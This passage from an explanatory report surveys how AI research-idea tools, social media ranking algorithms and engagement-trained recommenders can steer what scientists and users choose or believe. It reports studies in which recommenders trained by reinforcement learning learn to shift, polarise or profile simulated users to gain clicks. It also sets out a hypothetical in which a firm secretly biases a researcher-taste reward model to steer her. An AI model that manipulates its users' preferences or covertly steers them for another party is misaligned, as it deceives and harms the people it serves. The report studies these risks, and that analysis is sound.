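| Sixty laboratories follow it | 19 | 2 | 37 |

Once laboratories follow the ranking, it appears to predict discoveries very well, even though science makes about eleven fewer discoveries because of it. If nobody had seen the ranking, the same comparison would have shown that it was poor. The results in Sourati and Evans avoid this problem, as Khosrowi accepts, because the system predicted discoveries that scientists had already made without its help. Later work uses the same kind of test. For example, *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reuses their benchmark and checks its predictions only against past discoveries.

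After release, developers could still test whether the ranking was good by counting failed projects as well as successful ones. Laboratories that studied the first question succeeded 30% of the time and the others 50%, but scientists often don't publish failed projects. The developers could also show some laboratories the questions in random order, as the National Bureau of Economic Research now does with its weekly email.

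How far a prediction can make itself true depends on what counts as success. Following a prediction can make someone more likely to test a drug, but it cannot make the drug work. In the Covid-19 test, however, a prediction counted as correct if a trial of the drug started. If doctors had chosen to test progesterone because a ranking recommended it, their trial would have made the prediction correct.

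Khosrowi's second concern is that nobody knows exactly what these systems predict. A tool that learns to forecast publications will learn everything that makes publication likely, including funding and good connections. If the rival firm pays for a lot of research on its compound, the tool will rank questions about the compound highly even if nobody has tampered with it. Brandt's success would then confirm that the question was well funded. The firm would have steered her by the same process of industrial selection that spread the arrhythmia researchers' methods. Khosrowi thinks developers move too easily from "scientists will probably study this" to "scientists should study this". He also rejects the opposite inference, that an idea is worth pursuing because scientists would otherwise miss it.

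The third concern is that a system which learns from published papers may be good at recombining familiar ideas but poor at finding new ways to think about a problem. The best question about nerve pain might not be among Brandt's ten, and she could succeed with one of them without finding that out.

The last concern is that the tool's suggestions may not match a scientist's values. Brandt might care most about patients who cannot tolerate the existing drugs, while the tool ranks highest whatever is likely to be published. She could describe her priorities to the tool at the start. Google's AI co-scientist allows something like this, since it proposes hypotheses in response to a written request. Khosrowi replies that scientists often work out their priorities during the research, and that the pressure to publish might lead them to adopt a suggestion without much thought.

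Much of this also applies to human advice. A supervisor who recommends a question also has her own interests and limited knowledge, and may take credit if the research succeeds. Khosrowi answers that automation repeats the same bias on a much larger scale. The difference would be serious if thousands of laboratories relied on a few systems, but he describes the adoption of these tools as still largely speculative.

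### What language models prefer

Researchers have recently begun to measure which research questions language models favour. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested eight models on 19 machine learning papers. They showed each model a paper's goal and results and asked it to choose between two next steps, one recommended in that paper and one from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders.

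Depending on the model, the models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random choices. They chose the alternative in both orders for 15% to 36%. In the remaining pairs, the choice changed with the order, so a researcher would have got different advice if she had listed her options the other way round.

Trehan and Chopra counted two models as agreeing on a pair if both chose the authors' direction, both chose the alternative, or both changed their answer with the order. Any two models agreed on 51% to 80% of the pairs, with an average of 62%. On average, each model consistently chose the alternative for 26% of the pairs. Two models both did so for 15.6% of the pairs, compared with about 7% if they had decided independently. This could mean that the models share a bias, or that the alternative was sometimes plainly the better idea.

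People might have made similar choices. In a small pilot, ten participants saw some of the same pairs, each in only one order, and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. When each order is counted separately, the models' average rates were between 59% and 67%. The authors' recommendation is also an imperfect standard, because authors do not always go on to do the future work they propose.

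In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models access to the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025. They collected more than 90,000 research proposals from the models and compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. In the literature they cited, the proposals were about 26% as similar to the 2026 papers as those papers were to one another. In their ideas, they were 18% as similar. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but seldom arrived at the same approaches.

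When the models could choose their own topics, they also tended to repeat themselves. On a scale where 100% means that a proposal shares nothing with its nearest neighbours, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored between 13% and 19%, while the human papers scored between 84% and 88%. Assigning topics made the proposals much more varied. A hundred laboratories that asked this model for an idea without specifying a topic might get rather similar answers, even if nobody intended this.

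Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas matched no human paper. Sourati and Evans found promising results for alien ideas, but on a very different task. Their system only had to pair a known material with a known property, and the result was evaluated by calculation. The language models had to write a whole research plan, which people judged. The expert ratings support Khosrowi's worry about novelty, at least for language models in computing.

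Neither of these studies covers medicine. The nearest evidence is *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026), which concerns two models' quality ratings of published articles, not their choice of research questions. Mike Thelwall asked the models to score 73,489 articles from 15 life and health science journals for rigour, originality and significance, on the scale British universities use for research assessment. He then checked which words were more common in articles that scored above the median.

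OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to those about surveys, patients and students. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring articles and 3.2% of the lower-scoring ones. The strongest association was with the word "we", which reflects writing style more than research topic.

Thelwall doesn't claim that these patterns are biases, since the virus articles may have been better. But Google's Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did, so at least one of the two models must score some topics unfairly. A tool that ranked Brandt's ten questions by such a score might put laboratory work on nerve cells above a trial with patients. She couldn't easily tell whether this ranking reflected the merits of the questions or a bias in the model.

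### A model of one researcher's taste

A general-purpose model will often misjudge what a particular researcher finds interesting. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns this from the researcher's own ratings. Five language models wrote 2,000 ideas in response to 400 real requests for research ideas. Two doctoral researchers rated each idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it, and three language models also acted as raters.

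The system then trains two models for each rater. The first, a *reward model*, learns to predict how the rater would score a new idea. The second generates ideas, and training pushes it towards those that the reward model scores highly:

reward = predicted rating − penalties for poor quality.

The penalties apply to ideas with faults such as misrepresenting earlier work, repeating it or being hard to carry out. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, so that persuasive wording does not raise the score.

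The two researchers then compared ideas from their own version of TIGER with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model. One preferred TIGER's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, for a total of 36 out of 60. These results are encouraging but weak, since 60 coin tosses would produce at least 36 heads about 8% of the time.

There is stronger evidence that the reward models learned something about taste, though most of what they learned was not specific to individual researchers. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two ideas a researcher had rated higher.

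| Reward model learned from | Correct for researcher 1 | Correct for researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 77% | 75% |
| Researcher 2 | 75% | 80% |
| A language model's ratings | 54% to 67% | 46% to 62% |

Each researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences almost as well as their own. If this held more widely, a firm could learn from a willing colleague most of what would attract Brandt. But two people are far too few to establish this, and they may have had similar training.

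A reward model of this kind only predicts what a researcher will like, so it can be used to serve her or someone else. Suppose it predicts that Brandt would give 1.4 to an idea for studying her drug and 1.2 to an equally sound idea for studying the rival compound. As designed, the system would learn to offer ideas like the first. If the rival firm secretly added a bonus of 0.3 for any idea involving its compound, the second would score 1.5 and the system would learn to offer ideas like that instead. Brandt would have little reason to suspect anything, because the suggestion would be sound and suit her taste. The quality penalties would help the firm by removing weak ideas that might make her suspicious.

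Gu and colleagues trained and tested TIGER only to serve the researcher's own preferences. They kept the idea generator small enough that a researcher could run it on her own hardware, without sending unpublished ideas to an outside company. This would protect her from a firm that controls an online service, provided that she trained the system herself or could check how someone else had trained it.

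### Whether anyone changed project

None of these studies tested whether AI suggestions changed which project a scientist chose. The researchers who rated TIGER's ideas said which they preferred, but Gu and colleagues did not track what those researchers worked on afterwards. Khosrowi describes a much larger evaluation of SciMuse, another system that generates research ideas, in which 110 Max Planck research group leaders rated 4,400 suggestions. The leaders rated nearly a quarter of the suggestions 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest, but they may not have pursued the ideas they found interesting.

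The closest example to an AI system changing a research project comes from Imperial College London. Biologists there gave Google's AI co-scientist a question about gene transfer between bacteria that they had already answered in unpublished experiments. Its top hypothesis matched their answer. They also reported that some of its five highest-ranked hypotheses "opened new research avenues in our laboratories". This suggests that AI can influence what a laboratory studies, but it is one group's account of a trial that Google arranged, and nobody knows what the group would have studied otherwise.

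Khosrowi calls for experiments on how these systems affect research, and a simple one would provide much of the missing evidence. Researchers could give a few hundred laboratories lists of ten suitable questions, each list in random order, and record what every laboratory was working on two years later. If the laboratories took up the first question more often than the tenth, the order alone would have redirected their research. To measure deliberate steering, the researchers could secretly favour one topic in half of the lists, telling the laboratories beforehand only that some lists might be slanted.

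## The X and Meta experiments on feed ranking

Experiments on social media have given people different feeds and then asked them what they believe, which the trials of Wikipedia articles and tweets did not do. The participants were ordinary American users, and the questions were about politics. Some scientists find papers through social media, but none of the experiments tested scientists or asked about a scientific question.

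### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023 users of X could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, which was the default, showed posts that X's algorithm chose and ordered, including many from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used these two feeds to run an experiment without X's help. The polling firm YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023, and they were randomly assigned to use one tab or the other. About seven weeks later, 4,965 of them completed a second survey. Around 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

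Before the experiment, about a quarter of the participants used the chronological feed and the rest used the algorithmic one. Random assignment moved some people in each group to the other feed, which created two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off.

| Share of participants after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
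|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0).

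A survey with many questions will turn up some differences by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). A standard deviation (s.d.) measures how much people differ from each other. An effect of 0.1 s.d. is small and one of 0.8 is large. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th.

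The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. The combined estimate for the two outcomes was almost exactly zero.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of the political outcomes. This comparison included 3,759 people, three times as many as the comparison for switching it on, so it would very probably have detected a shift of 0.12 standard deviations. Given the margins of error, chance is also unlikely to explain the difference between the effects of switching it on and switching it off.

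After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as those who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm had already moved its long-standing users by a similar amount. But it could be a coincidence, because the two groups had chosen their original settings themselves and differed in age, race and education.

### New accounts that users kept following

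To find out what the algorithm promotes, Gauthier and colleagues paid some participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts on each of their two feeds. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 22% and 27%. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts made up 32% and 33%, so even the algorithmic feed contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Opinion moved to the right after a fairly slight change in the balance of posts. The reduction in news may have mattered as much as the extra conservative posts, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

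Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to changes in whom users followed. People who switched the algorithm on started following some of the accounts it showed them, particularly those of conservative activists. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm. People who later switched it off did not noticeably change whom they followed, so they would keep receiving those posts.

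This is probably part of the explanation, but perhaps not all of it. Fewer than four extra people in a hundred followed any conservative account, while views on Zelensky shifted by more than seven in a hundred. Both figures are imprecise, and people who already followed conservatives may have followed more of them. Still, some participants may have changed their minds without following anyone new, and then had no particular reason to change back. Gauthier and colleagues also accept that people who choose a chronological feed may differ in personality from those who don't, and may react differently to the same posts.

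Scientific reading services could have a similar lasting effect. If Brandt sets up an alert for an author because a recommended paper impressed her, she will receive that author's new papers for years, even if she never looks at another recommendation.

The trial does not show that anyone at X wanted to make users more conservative. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain, in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), that the change could be a by-product of promoting whatever attracts attention, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content. An earlier study supports this explanation. It found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. Gauthier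 and colleagues think the effects also depend on what a platform's owner wants, but their data cannot distinguish deliberate steering from a side effect.

### Switching the algorithm off at Facebook and Instagram

Before the X trial, the best evidence came from a large collaboration between academics and Meta. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. But the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

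Other trials at Meta also produced no detectable change in political attitudes. One removed reshared posts, another showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and a third removed political advertisements. In the Nature commentary *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the collaboration's results showed the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing news feeds.

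In July 2026 researchers from the same project reported on a trial that removed posts by sources that repeatedly publish falsehoods. According to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), this did not measurably shift anyone's beliefs. Most users rarely saw such posts anyway, so removing them can't have changed most feeds much. The result is also weak evidence about whether a selection of true material can steer someone.

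The Meta trials are consistent with the X trial. Guess and colleagues switched the ranking algorithm off, and switching it off made no difference on X either. They did not test the effect of moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. That would have been hard to do on Facebook by 2020, because nearly everyone there had been reading a ranked feed for years.

Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts users off from the accounts they follow. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated their accounts became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, people who deactivated reported fewer net votes for Trump, although this result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

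Part of the difference may come from the platforms. About half the posts in the X participants' feeds were political, and an algorithm has more opportunity to influence political views when people come to a platform for politics. The choice of questions also matters. The X trial found effects on topics then in the news, but not on party loyalty or feelings towards the other party, which are harder to change. Earlier exposure to the algorithm is the best-supported explanation, because it also accounts for the difference between the two halves of the X trial, which used the same platform and questions.

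### Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, raised a different problem with the Meta trial. Guess and colleagues did not account for a temporary change Meta made to Facebook's algorithm after the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Meta made 63 such emergency changes to the news feed in 2020, and the public doesn't know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did. For part of the trial, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

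Meta's emergency measures mainly cast doubt on the Meta experiment's finding that the algorithmic feed contained less untrustworthy material, which might have been true only while the measures were in force. They cast less doubt on its finding about political attitudes. A more cautious algorithm could have made the two feeds more alike and hidden an effect on attitudes, but Meta's measures can't explain why switching the algorithm off didn't change attitudes on X three years later.

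The dispute also concerned the study's independence. Meta funded it and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though it had no right to approve the results before publication, according to University College Dublin. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by working independently of X. But they acknowledge that they too could have missed a change to the algorithm, because a platform can alter its ranking during a study without telling outside researchers.

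### Moving hostile posts up or down

In the X and Meta trials, the researchers compared feeds that the platforms had designed. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead first decided which way they wanted to shift people's attitudes, then reordered the feeds to do it. This makes their experiment the closest of the three to steering, although the participants had agreed to take part.

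Researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and asked them to install a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. Each time a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to a language model. The model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

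After three days without any changes, the experiment ran for a week. In one group of 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half. In another group of 529, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds to the feeds of a random half. The rest of each group saw their usual feed. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

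| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth, day after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Change in warmth, while reading the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |

The results from the day after the experiment are only just statistically significant, and either effect could be close to zero. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as Piccardi and colleagues had predicted, and chance alone would produce such a pair of results about once in 3,000 attempts. People who saw more hostile posts also felt angrier and sadder while reading, but these feelings had faded by the next day.

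The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) reports that participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The 23% increase that produced the negative effect was therefore only roughly four extra hostile posts a day. Removing about fifteen a day had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Adding a hostile post may have a larger effect than removing one, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

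About 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had not removed any posts. But participants saw very few of the posts the extension moved down, because they would have had to scroll a long way to reach them.

The method also did not require control of X, so anyone who can persuade people to install a browser extension could use it to reorder their feeds. The same approach should work on search results. If Brandt installed a free extension that summarised papers, its maker could rearrange her literature searches without the search engine company knowing.

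### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension for longer and with more people. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X when they used a desktop computer. The researchers tested five alternative rankings. Three promoted posts that were compassionate or well reasoned, or that appealed to both parties. Another replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fifth added articles from 95 news organisations on subjects that interested the user, bringing news to as much as 15% of the feed.

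Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, narrowing the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale. All five estimated effects were in the intended direction, but only two were statistically significant on their own. One of those two rankings added news, and the other moved constructive posts up and insulting or outraged ones down.

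Stray and colleagues see their result as similar to that of Piccardi and colleagues. The similarity suggests that reordering a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, but that the effect does not keep growing, since months of reordering moved people no further than a week had. The comparison is rough, because the rankings promoted different posts and participants could still see their normal feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

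None of the five rankings made people detectably better informed about the news, even the one that filled up to 15% of their feed with news articles. This result surprised Stray and colleagues, and it may be the most relevant one for scientists. People can evidently scroll past a lot of information without learning much from it.

### Limits of the evidence

The X trial's main result depends on just 580 people who switched to the algorithm and 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats hardly changing, but the groups are too small to test this reliably by party. The evidence on followed accounts comes from even fewer people, because fewer than half of these participants shared their account names.

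The experiments also relied almost entirely on survey answers to measure outcomes. Participants in the X trial knew which feed they were using, so some may have answered differently because they were thinking about the algorithm. But it's hard to see why this would have turned them against Zelensky. Gauthier and colleagues also recorded directly which accounts participants chose to follow, and those choices moved in the same direction as the survey answers. None of the surveys shows whether anyone voted differently.

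The experiments also took place in the United States, and both browser-extension experiments ran around the time of a bitter election. Many participants already had strong political loyalties and heard about the same events from television, friends and candidates. An algorithm might influence people more when they care less about a subject, or less when there is little heated content to promote.

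### Whether scientists would be easier to move

Scientists seem likely to resist a slanted feed on technical questions, because they can judge the quality of a study and one feed supplies only part of what they read. Some also have firm views on the questions they study. If the suggestive split by party in the X trial is real, the algorithm mostly moved people who already sympathized with its message, and a pharmacologist convinced that the nerve pain drug works might be as unmoved as the Democrats were.

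Other features of the trials suggest the opposite. Opinions on current issues changed on X, while party loyalty did not. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from Roland Hodler's university, suggests that such opinions may be easier to change than deeper political identities. Few people are as loyal to a view about nerve pain as they are to a party. Education doesn't seem to have protected the participants either, since the group whose opinions changed had begun on the chronological feed, and 63% of that group had a college degree.

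Scientists also have a professional duty to change their minds when the evidence changes, while a partisan can ignore an unwelcome post. Brandt would be a poor pharmacologist if she ignored five competent trials that had failed. The lack of any gain in news knowledge offers only limited reassurance, because someone choosing a project reads far more carefully than someone scrolling through Facebook. A nerve pain drug also gets much less independent coverage than the war in Ukraine, so a slanted selection of evidence about it would be contradicted less often.

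Scientists are probably harder to influence than ordinary users on questions they have worked on for years, and easier to influence on neighbouring questions, where they know enough to follow the papers but have no settled opinion. Researchers looking for a new project are often considering these neighbouring questions, and even a small effect would change some of their decisions. If a hundred pharmacologists were evenly divided between two projects, and their preferences followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 s.d. towards one of them would change the choice of about five pharmacologists.

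## Recommender systems trained for long-term engagement

The shift in opinion among X users may have been a by-product of promoting whatever attracts attention. Computer scientists have worked out that a system trained to keep people clicking may learn to change their tastes systematically if doing so brings more clicks. Researchers use the term *preference shift* for a change in what a user wants or believes that is caused by what the system showed them.

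Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. There is also a field experiment on ordinary users of a video platform and a small study of film enthusiasts, but nothing on scientists.

### The next click and the next ten

Suppose a user clicks on topic A half the time when the system shows it to her. She clicks on topic B 30% of the time at first, but that rate rises by 10 percentage points each time the system shows her B, up to 90%. The table gives her expected clicks over ten recommendations.

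| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 5.0 |
| Always show B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 each | 6.9 |

A system that ranks by the next click compares A's 50% chance of a click with B's 30% and shows A. The comparison never changes, so it shows A ten times and leaves her tastes as they were. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error on the total reward from a whole sequence of actions. A system trained this way would learn to show B, which gets 1.9 more clicks over ten rounds. It would change her from someone who preferred A into someone who clicks on B nine times in ten, although its developers had asked only for clicks.

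The result depends on how many rounds are counted in training. B's total is lower than A's through the fourth round, equal to it after the fifth, and higher from the sixth. Developers also usually give later rewards less weight, using a number called the discount factor. If each click counts for 70% as much as one in the round before, A is slightly ahead over the ten rounds, but at 80% B is.

Next-click ranking doesn't fully protect her either. Recommenders sometimes show people unfamiliar items to find out whether they like them. If a next-click system happened to show her B three times for this reason, her chance of clicking on it would reach 60%, and the system would show her B from then on.

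### Choosing among short-sighted systems

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found another way short-sighted systems can come to benefit from changing their users. They simulated a news service with several types of reader. In each round one reader arrives, and the system predicts which type of article the reader will click and puts it at the top. The reader's interest in that topic then grows, an assumption based on research in which people found a fake story more believable after seeing it. Readers of that type also become more likely to return if they are interested in the top article, and less likely if they are not.

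Krueger and colleagues trained the system only to predict the current click, so its training gave it no reward for changing later readers. They ran 20 copies at once. After every ten rounds, they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth and made small random changes to the settings. A copy could do well either by predicting better or because its readers had become easier to predict.

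With this selection, accuracy rose faster and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The audience also changed faster, typically until only one type of reader was left. The extra drift appeared only in copies that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak systems could not cause it.

In a simpler test, a system could give up half a point in one round to gain a full point in the next. A system trained with a common learning method that counted only the present round should not have made this trade, but in three runs out of five it did so 80% to 90% of the time, without any selection. The system usually repeated its last choice, so the method credited gains from earlier sacrifices to the current one. Setting the discount factor to zero may therefore not be enough to make a system short-sighted.

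Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem by moving the copies between separate groups of readers, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused in its readers. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Profiling, polarising and satisfying

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) named and precisely defined the problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommendation can raise the system's reward directly, if the user clicks on it, or indirectly, by changing the user's opinions so that she clicks more later. They say a system *exploits user tampering* if its recommendations sometimes differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. The long-term system in the example of topics A and B meets this definition, because it would have shown A if the user's interest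 in B had stayed at 30%.

They then trained a system on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It recommended 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for clicks. The strongly left-wing user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever a partisan user received an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on articles from their own side rose, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research that found exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

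With left-wing users, the system learned a strategy in three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed left-wing and centrist articles, and the user's clicks revealed where they stood.
2. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked.
3. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to a user who had become more left-wing.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist user mostly centrist articles, since nothing it showed could change that user's opinions. It also used the three stages on partisans who were not included in its training.

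A much simpler program got about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first ten rounds and then staying with whichever source had the best record. The trained system gained little from polarising people, yet it arrived at the same strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They take this as a further reason to worry. But it also means that, in this simulation at least, a platform could give up the strategy and lose almost no clicks.

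### Penalising preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict and prevent changes in users' preferences before a platform releases a system. They modelled each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and users valued items more the closer the items lay to that direction. All users started near 130 degrees. Following a rule borrowed from economics, they gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there.

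Carroll and colleagues compared a system trained on the next choice with one trained on the whole sequence. They also trained a long-term system with a penalty, which judged each choice in three ways and added up the results:

reward = value by current tastes + value by original tastes + value by "natural" tastes.

"Natural" tastes are those the user would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. The table shows the total value of what users chose.

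| Judged by | Next choice | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Original tastes | 2.0 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| "Natural" tastes | 2.0 | −1.1 | 4.6 |

The long-term system got the most engagement by drawing users into one small region of the circle, where their choices had no value by their original tastes. The next-choice system moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the ordinary long-term system, though Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight. A company that depends on advertising might not accept that loss.

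The penalty would not always prevent a shift. In the example of topics A and B, always showing A scores 5.0 on each measure, or 15.0 in total. Always showing B scores 6.9 by the user's current tastes, 3.0 by her original tastes and about 5.2 by her "natural" tastes, because a random feed would show her B half the time and increase her interest in it anyway. The total is about 15.1, so the recommender would still show B. The outcome depends on which feed counts as leaving the user alone. The same question makes it hard to say how far Brandt's feed has harmed her.

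In science, a strong penalty for changing users' minds could also cause harm. A system might not show a pharmacologist well-run trials in which a drug failed, because they could change her mind about the drug. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system should not simply try to keep preferences fixed. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change people without adding one to keep them the same, because people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments or evidence.

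Platforms can't observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the systems correctly but overrated the worst one, the ordinary long-term system, estimating its total at 8.9 when the true figure was 6.3. A platform that relied on such a model might release a system that changes its users more than the model predicted.

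### What simulated users can show

All three teams designed their simulated users to be changeable. Krueger and colleagues made interest grow with every exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing articles polarise users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The simulations show that ordinary training can produce systems that exploit such a weakness, since nobody programmed the three-stage strategy. But they can't show how changeable real people are, or whether a system could detect the change among everything else that affects them.

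The simulations also left out everything in users' lives except the feed. A real left-wing reader talks to friends and watches television, and may get bored and close the app after a few right-wing articles. The trial on X suggests that real feeds do change opinions, but much less than the feeds in these simulations.

### What platforms use now

Most platforms keep their ranking designs confidential. X is the main exception, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how its ranking has developed. In the code that the company published in 2023, a model predicted how likely the user was to react to each post in various ways, and the system combined the predictions into a weighted sum:

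score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + terms for other reactions.

X published its code again in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X had removed all the hand-designed features and most of the rules of thumb from the system. A model based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI, now predicts a user's reactions from their history. xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation for the code, describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions, as before. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the one for replies cut from 13.5 to 5.0.

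A change like this can reorder everyone's feed. Take two posts, and suppose that the other two weights stayed the same:

| | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.285 | 0.200 |
| Post 2 | 5% | 1% | 3% | 0.440 | 0.185 |

Post 2 loses first place even though neither the posts nor the user has changed. Platforms adjust such weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated its file once since releasing the code.

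The formula scores each post by the reactions to that post and has no term for what the user will do next month. On paper, X's ranking is therefore much closer to the next-click system than to the long-term one. But engineers still have to choose the weights, and *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that platforms typically do this with A/B tests, which give different versions of a feed to different users so that engineers can keep the better one. This resembles the selection that Krueger and colleagues simulated. If a test ran for weeks, the winner might be the version that had changed its users in the way that most benefited the platform, even though each version ranked posts only by immediate reactions. Nobody has shown that this happens at X.

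X's published code, like Semantic Scholar's, reveals less than it seems to. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, says in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, but that a trained model now selects the posts. A preference inside such a model would not be visible in the code.

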